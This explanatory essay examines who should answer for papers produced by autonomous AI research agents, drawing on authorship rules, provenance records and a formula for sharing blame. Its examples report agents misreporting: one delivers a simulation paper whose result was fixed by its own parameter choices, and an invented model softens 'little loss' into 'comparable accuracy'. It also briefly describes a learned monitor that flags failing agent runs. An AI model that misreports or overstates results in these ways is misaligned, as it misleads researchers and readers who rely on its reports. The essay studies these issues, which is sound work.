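# Human responsibility, agent provenance and the traces needed to oversee autonomous research systems

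## What are autonomous research systems, and what is the dispute about?

An autonomous research system is software, built on language models, that carries out several stages of a scientific study without step-by-step human direction. It may form the hypothesis, run the experiments and draft the paper. It contains one or more agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it plans, uses tools and acts on the results. The harness is the more conventional software around the model that supplies the tools, stores the records and enforces rules on each step. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), such agents differ from ordinary prompting in that the system, rather than the human, chooses the next action in at least one stage of the research.

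The idea of automating research is older than language models. Ding and colleagues trace it to the "Robot Scientist" programme, which automated the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genomics two decades ago. Those machines logged their hypotheses in a form that other software could read, so a sceptic could audit a claim afterwards. Newer systems cover more of the work and do it much faster. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *AI for Auto-Research* that The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI, wrote complete papers for about $15 each, and that a system called FARS produced 100 papers in 228 hours. The dispute is over who should decide whether to vouch for papers like these, and how complete a record of the run they need.

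### One run, from question to manuscript

Surveys differ in how they divide the research process. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) lists five stages: literature, hypothesis, experiment, validation and reporting. Kong and colleagues list eight, which extend beyond reporting to peer review, rebuttal, slides and social media posts.

In an invented but ordinary case, a researcher asks an autonomous research system whether a shorter training schedule can match the standard one for small image classifiers, then goes home. The system searches the literature, finds that someone has already tested the schedule on one type of network, and narrows the question to another type. It writes down a hypothesis that the schedule will halve training time with no loss of accuracy, and a plan to run five repetitions on each of three datasets. It then writes the code and starts the runs. One dataset does not fit in memory,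 so the agent drops it. The shorter schedule matches the standard one on one of the remaining datasets and does slightly worse on the other, so the agent changes the claim from "no loss" to "little loss". A second agent, prompted to act as a critic, objects that badly chosen settings made the standard schedule too easy to match. The first agent repeats the comparison, finds a wider gap on one dataset, and limits the claim to the other. The system then drafts a manuscript, an automated reviewer asks for one more experiment, and the system returns to the coding stage.

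In that run, the question changed once, the plan three times and the claim twice, all before anyone came back to the office. A competent student would have made most of these changes. The dropped dataset is harder to assess. Memory may have been the only reason for dropping it, but if partial results on it had already looked bad, a reader would want to know, and the finished manuscript could look the same either way. Claims can also change during drafting, which is easy to miss because a revision can turn "little loss" into "comparable accuracy" without a new experiment.

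ARIS, one of the systems that Kong and colleagues describe, ran more than 20 experiments overnight, cut claims that its evidence did not support and raised its draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 over repeated rounds of review. In *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026), a case study in the spectroscopy of stars, the agents noticed that a magnesium signal in cool stars did not change steadily in one direction, and a critic agent challenged the interpretation. The human authors decided to keep the diagnostic in the paper and to explain which reference comparison would test whether it was physically accurate.

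### How far the systems work unaided

*AutoResearch AI*, a survey from May 2026, grades autonomy from L0 to L4. At L0, people do everything, and at L1, AI helps with bounded tasks such as summarising papers. At L2, AI carries out substantial work and people verify it, and at L3, it leads while people deal with the exceptions. At L4, research could proceed from end to end with no person needed for routine progress. The survey places each system at the lowest level consistent with its demonstrated role, and puts none above L2. Its L2 systems include AI Scientist-v2, which goes from idea to manuscript; ERA, which writes scientific software by searching through many candidate programs; Robin, which links hypotheses to the analysis of experiments; and Google's Co-Scientist, which generates and debates hypotheses.

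A level is a coarse summary of several more informative variables. Task substitution describes which stages the system carries out itself and which it only speeds up. Decision authority is control over how to frame the problem, which branch to follow, what to reject and when to stop. Responsibility retention describes who remains answerable for unsupported claims and for correcting them. The survey adds a fourth variable, workflow closure, which describes whether the stages form a connected loop or are strong individually but disconnected.

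In practice, a system can have some of these without the others. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, recount how the microbiologist Jose Penadés and his collaborators asked Google's system how certain genetic elements spread across bacterial species. In two days it reached the answer they had already verified by experiment but not yet published. The system supplied the hypothesis, but people had chosen the question and already had the evidence. Decision authority can also be left unassigned within a team of agents. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), labels such as "planner" and "critic" describe expected functions and may not specify decision rights, so a critic agent may find a fault but have no power to stop the work.

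Newer systems take over more of the decisions. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) presents a system of the same name that takes a problem from a person and works without intervention until it has a paper and a working codebase. Its methods consistently outperformed the best human-designed models, and AI reviewers rated its papers higher on average than human-written ones. The performance result is good evidence of capability, but how much the ratings show depends on how closely the AI reviewers agree with experts. That agreement matters for the L3 label, which requires science that stays credible when people stop routinely checking it.

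| System | Work it takes over | Who decides | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Literature search, hypotheses, simulated debate | Scientists pose the question and choose what to pursue | The scientists |
| Agents in the stellar spectroscopy study | Code, evaluation, literature work, figures, draft text | The human authors, on direction, interpretation and reporting | The human authors |
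| ScientistTwo | Everything from baselines to the finished paper | A person on the problem, the system on the rest | Whoever publishes the paper |

The last column hardly changes. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) point out in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that most publishers and journals bar AI systems from authorship. A human name therefore goes on the paper, however little that person did.

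### Provenance, traces and the PROV vocabulary

A trace is the full stored record of a run, including prompts, tool calls, program output, messages between agents and successive drafts. Provenance is a narrower record of where a result came from, including its inputs, the steps that produced it and who or what performed them. An auditor can often get it from a trace. A trace may also contain a reason record, the part showing what caused a claim or plan to change and on what evidence.

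The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for provenance in 2013 under the name PROV. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) builds it from three basic types. An entity is a thing of any kind, physical, digital or conceptual, so a dataset counts and so does a claim. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or generates entities. An agent is whoever or whatever bears some responsibility for an activity, and this can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. In slightly simplified PROV notation, the part of the invented run in which the critic's objection leads to a repeated comparison and a narrower claim looks like this:

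```
used(rerun, dataset_A)
used(rerun, critic_comment)
wasGeneratedBy(results_2, rerun)
wasAssociatedWith(rerun, analysis_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(analysis_agent, researcher)
used(rewrite, results_2)
wasGeneratedBy(claim_3, rewrite)
wasDerivedFrom(claim_3, claim_2)
```

The third version of the claim derives from the second, through a rewriting step that used new results. The analysis agent produced those results in a rerun it performed on the researcher's behalf, with the critic's comment as one of the inputs.

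None of those eight lines records the reason for the rewrite. The formal specification, W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), notes that an activity can use one thing and generate another without the second deriving from the first. For example, a painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, a log showing that an agent opened a results file and then edited a claim does not establish that the results prompted the edit. PROV does treat plans as entities, because plans evolve, so a record can hold both the plan with three datasets and the later one with two. A designer could also use an extension to attach a reason to the rewriting step, but the core vocabulary does not require one.

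### Causing a result, explaining it and answering for it

PROV's notion of responsibility is broad enough to include a grammar checker. In the dispute over autonomous research, the word means something stricter, the duty of a person or institution to answer for a result and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Judgment should come first, and means deciding what is worth studying, whether the evidence is good enough and what anyone may claim from it. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) gives an example of such judgment in its report on agents that search for new distributed computing protocols. People decide which safety guarantees a protocol needs, how to trade speed against cost and how broadly a measured improvement applies.

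Resnik and colleagues, in the paper on authorship, separate causal from moral responsibility with the case of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the breakage. The parent had a duty to supervise and the capacity to understand that duty, and so takes the blame. Being able to explain is something else again. A language model can produce an account of how it reached an answer, and on their view this leaves it no more responsible than before, because it is not a moral agent. (They concede that some philosophers set the bar for moral agency lower.)

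Liability for an outcome requires more than having caused it and being able to explain it. In the paper on human values, Resnik and colleagues give three necessary conditions for responsibility: causal control over the outcome, a moral or legal duty regarding it, and the capacity to be held responsible. To be accountable, one must also have a duty to explain one's part and be subject to reward or punishment. In their hypothetical example, an AI system studies how much weight a roof can support but leaves out heavy snow, and the roof collapses and kills 50 people. The system helped to cause the deaths, and a good log might even show the missing variable, but the candidates for blame are the people who had the job of reviewing its work, the developers and the company that sold it. If none of them meets the usual conditions for responsibility, there is a responsibility gap.

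### Three positions

The first position is that a named person must judge the work and answer for it. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock say human authors must oversee the system, disclose what it did and handle questions and corrections after publication, because otherwise nobody could be held to account. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, likewise expect AI to explore and execute while people frame the problems, exercise critical judgment and remain accountable. The American research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which expresses the same view.

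Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) discuss agents in general in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*. They argue that responsibility stays "subjective and unenforced" unless records can trace a harm back through the components and parties that jointly produced it. In their view, records should therefore determine who is responsible. A party's share would depend on how much it contributed to the harm and whether it could reasonably have foreseen that harm.

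On the third position, humans make the judgements and agents need only keep accurate provenance. Zitnik (2026) describes a similar division in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, where scientists choose which experiments to pursue and AI maintains a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. The position is contentious because it claims that agents need do nothing more, which goes further than her description.

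Few authors hold a pure version of any of these positions. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock want disclosures that can serve as records in an investigation, and suggest a tracking identifier for every research agent. Hu and colleagues measure foreseeability by what a reasonably informed person in the same role should have anticipated. Somebody has to judge what that is, and they assign any remaining responsibility to institutions. *The second half of harness design* (2026) leaves routine work to agents and concentrates human judgment on decisions that may change the direction of the research, commit more resources or affect other people. It gives little weight to a final signature from someone who could neither understand nor change the process.

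The third position is the most convenient for a busy laboratory, but it depends on what a person can do with the record. Trattner (2026) observes in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* that journals ask whether researchers used AI, but not which choices it shaped. Fuller logs create a different problem. According to *Research with AI Agents* (2026), the recorded steps in complex systems are already too extensive for human review. Outsiders often get no log at all. Of 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run. In the invented study, an accurate provenance record would show three datasets in the first plan, two in the second, which agent made the change and at what hour. It is unclear whether the researcher who comes in the next morning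 could judge from this record if the claim should stand.

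## Why should a human researcher judge and answer for the results?

The researcher in the invented case could sign the manuscript the next morning without finding out why the third dataset disappeared. Defenders of human responsibility object to this for three reasons that are easy to confuse: a paper needs an author whom others can hold to account, work nobody has interpreted is not research, and people who sign a claim should know the grounds for it. These arguments support different duties, and some are stronger than others.

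### The authorship argument

The paper on authorship by Resnik and colleagues contains a full version of the first argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. An author must be someone whom others can hold morally responsible for the work.
2. Only a moral agent can bear that responsibility, and a moral agent is one who understands a duty and has an internal motivation to act on it.
3. Current AI systems have neither the understanding nor the motivation.
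4. Therefore no current AI system can be an author.

The first premise rests mainly on the need for a person to answer if, after publication, other laboratories fail to reproduce the data or a reader suspects that someone fabricated an image. Authors must also consent to publication, and Resnik and colleagues think only an autonomous moral agent can give valid consent. For the third premise, they point to a lack of evidence that current systems have what moral understanding seems to require, such as consciousness, a personal history or a capacity for guilt. They accept that later systems might have these, but they compare treating AI as a moral agent now, because of what it may become, to letting an eight-year-old vote because she will one day be an adult.

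Philosophers dispute the third premise, but the conclusion may not need it. In *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, Caparelli Piochi argues from the practical facts that an AI system cannot sign a copyright agreement, testify in a misconduct investigation or face professional sanctions. Even someone who thinks language models have a limited kind of moral agency would struggle to say what holding one responsible would involve.

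If machines cannot answer for the work but someone must, the responsibility falls to the people who used the system. On this basis, Resnik and colleagues give human authors duties of oversight, disclosure and accountability. They want researchers to treat the system like a graduate student who will make mistakes, and to report technical details such as its name and version. Accountability includes sharing data and code and responding to allegations of misconduct. United States federal rules allow a finding of misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, and Resnik and colleagues would consider it reckless to conduct research with AI without reviewing the output. They admit that such a charge would be unprecedented.

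If an agent does nearly everything and the person only reads and approves the draft, the paper has no eligible author by the usual standards. Resnik and colleagues argue that people should contribute more from the beginning. If it is too late for that, they suggest that someone could still audit the data, reproduce an experiment or propose another interpretation, though they consider this second best.

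In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, Levy (2024) disputes the first premise, arguing that often nobody in a large medical collaboration can answer for the whole paper. The data analyst may barely understand the hypothesis, and the lead author cannot verify that every site collected its data properly. A strict rule would therefore disqualify many human authors as well as AI systems. He sees three options: drop responsibility as a criterion, which may mean admitting AI authors; enforce it and deny many people authorship; or ask each author to answer only for their own contribution. Resnik and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that someone must be responsible when data or analyses turn out to be flawed. Their reply gives a good reason to want an answerable author but does not show that large collaborations have one.

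Levy's local option seems to be the best fix. It still excludes AI systems, which cannot take responsibility even for their own part. It also shows how an autonomous run differs from a human collaboration, in which somebody takes responsibility for the statistics even if the lead author could not. When an agent did the statistics, nobody is responsible for them until a person takes on that responsibility.

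### Interpretation as part of research

The authorship argument is mostly about what to do when something goes wrong. Even if nothing goes wrong, Hogg (2026) argues in *Agentic research is oxymoronic*, a comment in *Nature Astronomy*, using agentic language models eliminates human interpretation of scientific results. Hogg predicts that this will cause substantial distrust in the literature.

The claim in her title assumes that interpretation is part of research, rather than a step that follows it, and that a person must do the interpreting. The first premise is easy to accept. An agent can check a calculation against a known answer, but there is usually no known answer for what a surprising measurement means or whether it matters. The second premise is much harder to defend, and a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* shows why.

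In that evaluation of agents on 100 research tasks, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 simulated 400 farmers over 12 seasons to compare private aggregators with cooperatives. It used real cost data from Punjab, repeated the simulation with 60 random seeds, ran appropriate statistical tests and found a gap in how well the two arrangements included farmers. But the agent itself had set payment reliability at 0.72 for the aggregators and 0.9 for the cooperatives, and contract stability at 0.35 and 0.75. The gap followed from those settings, so the test could not have failed. The agent noted in its review that it had not yet shown any difference between real aggregators and real cooperatives, but delivered the paper anyway. The evaluators call this kind of output "honest-but-hollow".

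The agent interpreted its own result correctly. The problem was that no one decided to act on that interpretation, for example by dropping the causal claim or looking for data on real cooperatives. Hogg's argument seems stronger as a point about judgment than about the meaning of "research", because a method that works remains useful whatever one calls the process that found it.

Peiris (2026), in *Large language models are not the problem*, had taken a less worried view in the same journal. If a language model can replicate a scientist's contribution, she writes, the model is not at fault, and perhaps the field should be doing something better. This is a fair reply to the fear of being replaced, but it leaves open who should decide what a model's results mean.

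Hogg's prediction of distrust is a separate, empirical claim. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 Americans judged researchers who delegated part of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. Participants had less trust in a researcher who delegated to the language model and expected worse work. However, they were members of the public rather than scientists, and the experimenters did not tell them whether the researcher had checked the output.

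### Grounds for each claim

Mirończuk mainly argues that telling readers an agent did the work cannot by itself resolve their distrust. He holds that a person's responsibility for a claim is only nominal unless they have access to the reasons behind it. In a disclosure, the author reports where and how they used a model, but even a complete disclosure does not show that they have those reasons. The author needs authorial warrant, which Mirończuk defines as a contributor's capacity to understand, justify and defend the particular claims within their contribution. This definition follows Levy's local option, so nobody needs to hold warrant for the whole paper.

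Only some uses of a model put warrant at risk. Mirończuk separates routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, from cognitive delegation, in which the researcher uses a model's output as a basis for deciding what to study, which method to use or what the data mean. The same task can be either kind. Having a model collect candidate references is routine if the researcher assesses each source and does not assume that the list is complete. If she relies on the list to decide which literature counts, she has delegated part of her judgment.

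In the invented run, laying out the results table was routine, but dropping the dataset, tuning the standard schedule and narrowing the claim were not. Mirończuk permits cognitive delegation as long as the researcher evaluates the output in a way that suits the task. That means checking code with tests, review and reference data, considering alternatives to an interpretation, and having a defence of the chosen method that would satisfy a reviewer. He does not require that the researcher could have produced the result unaided.

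His practical test is whether she can reconstruct the reasoning without treating the model's output as sufficient justification. Suppose a colleague asks why the study used two datasets when the plan had three. "The agent dropped one" would be accurate provenance, but it wouldn't justify the change. She would begin to justify it by saying, "It did not fit in memory, and I checked that the agent had seen no results from it first." A good record would help her give the second answer, but only if she read it.

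Mirończuk suggests live questioning, without help from a model, as one way to check for this kind of understanding. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether it works fairly across disciplines and career stages. Researchers largely fail to meet even the weaker requirement of disclosing AI use. Mirończuk cites an analysis by He and Bu in which about 70% of journals had policies on AI use, but only about 0.1% of the full-text papers examined since 2023 contained an explicit disclosure. The rate was rising, but had reached only 0.43% by early 2025.

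### The responsibility gap

The authorship argument infers that a person must take the blame because the system cannot. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias explains how this inference can fail. He argues that we can justly hold people responsible only if we think they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had alternatives to choose from. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual specifies what the machine will do, which transfers control, and responsibility with it, from the manufacturer to the operator.

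Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that steers itself by comparing the ground ahead with terrain it has already crossed. The rover drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer chose a suitable algorithm and implemented it correctly, but the fatal decision depended on experience the rover gathered after landing. Neither person had enough control to deserve the blame, and Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

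In a footnote, Matthias rejects the remedy of having a human expert check each output and take responsibility for it. He is discussing a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, and he argues that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. Much the same is true of a research system whose appeal is that it works while the researcher sleeps.

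Resnik and colleagues know that their position can look harsh, since we do not usually hold a principal investigator fully responsible for a student's misconduct. They reply that it would be morally indefensible for nobody to be responsible when an agent fabricates data. Matthias would probably agree that this outcome is bad, but he argues that it does not justify blaming someone who had no control.

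A better answer, at least for papers, is that publishing is a separate act from running the agent. The rover was in the hole before anyone could intervene, but a researcher can hold a manuscript for a month before submitting it, and most of the harm from a false result comes after submission. She may have had no control over the agent's choice of datasets, but she fully controls whether to put her name to the paper. This argument does not cover harm during the run, such as when an agent deletes files or shares confidential data. Matthias's knowledge condition also still applies, because control over submission is of little use to a researcher who cannot tell whether the paper is sound.

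### Meaningful human control

The debate over autonomous weapons ran into the same difficulty and produced the principle of "meaningful human control". This principle holds that people, rather than computers, should remain in control of decisions about military force, and so remain morally responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the principle a philosophical basis with two conditions, drawing on the idea of "guidance control" from work on free will.

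The first condition is tracking, which an interview study with physicians, *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, summarises as the requirement that a system should respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. This differs from what engineers usually mean by control. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, the causal link between controller and machine matters less than whether the machine's behaviour would vary with the controller's reasons and goals. The second condition is tracing, which means that it must be possible to follow the system's actions back to a proper moral understanding in at least one person who designed the system or interacts with it.

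The farming simulation can serve as a test of both. If the person who set the task wanted to know how real cooperatives treat farmers, then to track her reasons the agent should have stopped, or looked for data, once it noticed that its own settings produced the gap. If she wanted only an illustration of how such a model behaves, carrying on would have been fine. An agent that delivers the same paper in either case is not tracking her reasons, even though her prompt caused everything it did.

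Suppose a researcher submits this paper under her own name. The tracing condition requires that she, or someone who built the system, understood that a few chosen numbers decided the result and what could follow if a ministry used it to decide whom to subsidise. If she read only the abstract, the condition fails, even though the agent commented its code and stated the limitation openly. It is met if she read the agent's review and withdrew the causal claim. A stored trace is not enough by itself, because tracing has to lead to a person who understands.

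Either condition can hold without the other. An agent might halt at the right moment for a researcher who doesn't know why it halted. Another researcher might fully understand a flaw but find that the agent ignores her instruction to fix it.

### What journals and conferences ask of authors

Publishers have mostly adopted the authorship argument but not the harder conditions. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires every author to contribute substantially to the work, draft it or review it critically, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for all aspects of it. Chatbots do not qualify because they cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, took the same position early. COPE (2023) added that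 AI tools cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright because they are not legal entities, and that human authors are fully responsible even for the parts a tool produced.

Later rules still require a human author and spell out more of the author's duties. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January, and under its *Use of AI by Authors*, failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. The journal norms in *AI and authorship* require authors to verify AI-assisted data, code, statistical claims and interpretations. Some venues have relaxed their limits on AI use. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned text generated by language models for 2026. For 2027, *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) allows authors to create content with AI if they disclose it and remain fully responsible.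 All these rules rely on authors' promises, and the venues have no routine way to check whether an author understands the paper.

AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it, according to *Explaining the New Policies* from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The organisers worry about mediocre papers, speakers who cannot answer basic questions and the number of submissions. Submissions to ITCS, another theory conference, had just risen by 66%. For 2027, STOC allows each person to appear on at most five submissions. All authors must be human, their names appear on the paper and the papers are public. Authors may use language models but must disclose any substantive use.

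Each submission also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the author must be visible, the presentation itself must not be AI-generated, and the talk should reflect the authors' own understanding. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

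The two previous editions of STOC drew about 800 submissions each. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new limits, and the public list shows 1,665. A cap of five papers per person does not limit how many people submit, and nobody knows what the total would have been without it. If every listed paper has a video, the recordings total roughly 550 to 830 hours. With one viewer per video, that is about six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members, which is tedious but possible.

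A recording is still a weaker test than a conversation, because an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote and a reviewer cannot interrupt to ask why a lemma needs its third assumption. The organisers call the rules experiments. Unlike a tick-box declaration, the rules do at least test whether the author understands the work.

### Answering for work one cannot judge

All of this assumes that the people who must answer for a paper can judge it, but being responsible for it doesn't give them the time or expertise to do so. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) raises this problem for research software. If an agent drafts the test, the message describing the change and the record of the decision, a researcher could accept all three without understanding any of them.

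Writers on meaningful human control had made a similar complaint about requiring an operator "in the kill chain" of an automated weapon. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* calls that requirement too loose, because operators have limited information and little time, and tend to accept what the machine proposes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a human presence guarantees little when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. A signature obtained under such conditions may even do harm, by giving readers unearned assurance and directing blame at a person who could not have caught the error.

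*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) treats a measured record as a firmer basis for trust than a reputation, which people rarely check. It recommends rerunning computations, having fresh agents review each result, and sampling the output as factories do when they cannot inspect every item. These checks take few resources and can be repeated, and there is no good reason to refuse them. But the paper concedes that a reviewing agent can miss the same errors as the agent it reviews. A successful rerun of the farming simulation would also have reproduced the same empty result.

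Defenders of human responsibility can reasonably reply that being unable to judge a paper is a reason not to publish it. On this view, responsibility should affect how a researcher works before she signs the paper. If she expects to face questions, and perhaps a finding of recklessness, she should delegate less or stop the run at points where she can still follow it. For this reason, Resnik and colleagues want people involved early and at the crucial decisions. They accept that this is less efficient, and say that accountability and rigour should not be sacrificed for efficiency. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* makes a related argument that tests and decision records do not supply understanding, but relieve the researcher of the mechanics and leave her responsible for understanding the work.

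She also has less to judge than the objection suggests. Caparelli Piochi proposes that authors answer for the validation protocol they design and carry out, for honesty about its limits and for the decision to publish despite the remaining uncertainty, but not for the model's internal logic, which may always remain opaque. In the invented study, the researcher could have required beforehand that both training schedules receive equal tuning and that the run pause before dropping any dataset. Checking those two points, where the study was most likely to go wrong, takes far less time than reading the whole log. Institutions can also help. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* suggests that they may need specialists in validating AI-assisted work.

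This answers the objection well when the researcher could have judged the work but did not bother. It is less convincing when she isn't able to judge the protocol itself, or when results arrive faster than she can check even the important parts. Defenders must then accept that some apparently good results will stay unpublished, possibly many. How many depends on how much people can check at the speed these systems work, which is an empirical question that authorship rules can't settle.

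## Why should the record of what the agent did decide who answers?

Under the usual authorship rules, the people who signed a faulty paper must answer for it. These rules are less useful when several parties contributed to the error and only some of them signed. A laboratory may run an agent on one company's model with a second company's tools, and each product may work as its maker described. Hu and colleagues start from a similar case, in which every skill (an add-on that equips an agent for some task) passes its own safety review, but an agent that combines them breaks regulations. Nobody designed the combination, so each party can blame another. Hu and colleagues propose recording how the run produced the harm, and they try to define what the record must contain.

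### Three requirements

They call the record "explicit provenance" and say it must have three properties. It must be quantifiable, so that an investigator can measure how much each component, and the party behind it, contributed to the harm. It must be traceable, so that these measurements are based on verified records of what happened and what each party knew. It must be "interventionable", meaning that the system produces the record continuously, while somebody can still stop the run.

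Hu and colleagues argue that each property needs the others. Without an execution record, the parties cannot settle a dispute over a measured contribution. A record that arrives after the harm can only help reconstruct it. A live monitor with no attribution can raise an alarm, but nobody can tell who is responsible.

Deciding who answers for a harm does not seem to require live intervention. An investigator can fairly blame a driver for a crash using evidence collected the next day. Being able to stop a run helps prevent harm, so it is a sensible requirement for operating agents safely, but the argument about responsibility depends on measurement and traceable evidence.

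### From contribution to share

The measurement begins with causal contribution, which Hu and colleagues define as a difference between two probabilities:

```
contribution of a party =
    probability of the harm on the actual run
  − probability of the harm with that party's decisions neutralised
```

Neutralising a party's decision means imagining the case without that decision, while keeping everything else fixed as far as that makes sense. The tool developer, for example, still supplies a tool. Hu and colleagues call this quantity a "theoretical anchor" because nobody can observe it directly. They expect investigators to approximate it by examining traces and permission records, removing components in controlled tests, and replaying the run with one thing changed.

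A party's contribution counts only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. This is a yes-or-no test, and a party that could not have foreseen the harm has a share of zero. The standard is what a reasonably informed party should have anticipated, so a company cannot escape responsibility by testing too little or keeping poor documentation.

Three rules then turn contributions into shares. Each party's share is proportional to its foreseeable contribution. All the shares, plus a remainder for institutions, add up to one. No party with a real and foreseeable contribution gets a share of zero. The remainder falls on bodies that could have closed the gap through standards, certification, monitoring or compensation, and failed to do so. Together the rules imply this formula:

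```
share of a party = (1 − institutional remainder)
                 × its foreseeable contribution
                 ÷ the sum of all foreseeable contributions
```

### A false claim in print

Suppose the invented study of training schedules is published with the false claim that the shorter schedule gives "comparable accuracy". Investigators find three decisions that contributed. The developer of a tuning tool had chosen a default that ended the search for good settings too early on long schedules, which made the standard schedule look weak. The laboratory had switched off a check that both schedules received equal tuning. The model provider had released an update that made the model more likely to soften bad news when redrafting, so it changed "little loss" to "comparable accuracy".

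The investigators replay the run many times, and it ends in a false claim 60% of the time. That rate falls to 40% with a better default in the tuning tool, 35% with the laboratory's check switched on, and 50% with the older model. The contributions are therefore 0.20 for the tool developer, 0.25 for the laboratory and 0.10 for the model provider.

The investigators decide that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of its update, so the foreseeable contributions total 0.45. They set the institutional remainder at 0.10, perhaps because the journal had no policy on checking such studies. That leaves 0.90 to divide. The tool developer's share is 0.90 × 0.20 ÷ 0.45 = 0.40, and the laboratory's is 0.90 × 0.25 ÷ 0.45 = 0.50.

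Other investigators could accept the same measurements, follow the same rules and reach different results:

| What the investigators decide | Tool developer | Laboratory | Model provider | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder 0.10, update's effect unforeseeable | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Remainder 0.40, update's effect unforeseeable | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Remainder 0.55, update's effect unforeseeable | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.55 |
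| Remainder 0.10, update's effect foreseeable | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The measurements determine only the ratio between the parties' shares. The tool developer's share is four-fifths of the laboratory's in every row, but the laboratory's share ranges from a quarter to a half. Hu and colleagues define the remainder as whatever the individual shares leave over, which restates the rule that the shares and the remainder add up to one. Somebody has to choose either the remainder or the total of the individual shares before the formula gives an answer. In the third row, each party's share equals its foreseeable contribution, and this satisfies every rule as well as the first row does.

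People also have to judge what was foreseeable. Whether the provider should have expected its update to soften bad news depends on what tests a competent provider runs and whether the problem was already known. A record might contain relevant evidence, such as a user's complaint from the month before, but someone would still have to judge whether one complaint was enough warning.

The contributions depend on the choice of baseline. The laboratory's contribution of 0.25 comes from comparing what it did with leaving an automatic check switched on. If a careful laboratory would also have had a researcher inspect the tuning by hand, the chance of a false claim might have fallen to 10%. The laboratory's contribution would then be 0.50, and its share would rise from 0.50 to 0.64, with the remainder still at 0.10.

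Hu and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a full allocation needs human judgment about foreseeability, authority and obligation, and that people should make and document those decisions before deployment. Their full scheme also scores each party along several dimensions, such as regulation, ethics and professional practice, and each field must choose its own weights. They answer the objection that the parties will never agree on the weights by saying that the scheme at least brings the disagreement into the open. This defence is reasonable, since the laboratory in the example can see that the dispute over the provider's foresight could change its share by 0.09, and can decide how hard to argue. But people may mistake a share of 0.41 for a measurement, even though half of what went into it was opinion.

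### When either cause would have been enough

The contribution formula has another weakness that better data would not fix. The study could have had two faults, each enough to make its claim false: the tuning tool severely weakened the standard schedule, and the laboratory's own script leaked test images into the training data for the shorter one. Correcting only one fault would leave the claim false, so the formula gives each party's decision a contribution of zero. The rule against zero shares does not apply, because it covers only contributions above zero. Institutions therefore bear all the responsibility, although both parties were careless.

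This problem, called causal overdetermination, affects other measures that change one party's actions at a time. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) describes two agents that accelerate from opposite sides towards a third between them. Its measure gives neither of them any individual responsibility for trapping the third, although they trap it together, and the paper recommends measures of group responsibility for such cases.

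*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) avoids assigning zero responsibility. When Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and either throw would have broken it, each has a degree of responsibility of one half, because each throw would have been decisive without the other. Hu and colleagues could borrow this solution, but they would have to decide which view of blame to keep. In the 2014 account, blame depends on the probabilities the person herself assigned to the possible situations, whereas Hu and colleagues hold everyone to an outside standard.

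### What the experiments measured

Hu and colleagues also report preliminary experiments on whether a monitor can detect trouble while an agent is still working. The monitor converts each step in the agent's log into a fixed format, with fields for the tool, its inputs and its result. It learns from past runs, labelled only as successes or failures, to score the risk that the current run will soon fail. Hu and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks: WebArena for web browsing, τ²-Bench for customer service, SkillsBench for tasks that use add-on skills, and TerminalBench for command-line work. On all four, the learned monitors did much better than both random scoring and a language model asked to judge the run so far.

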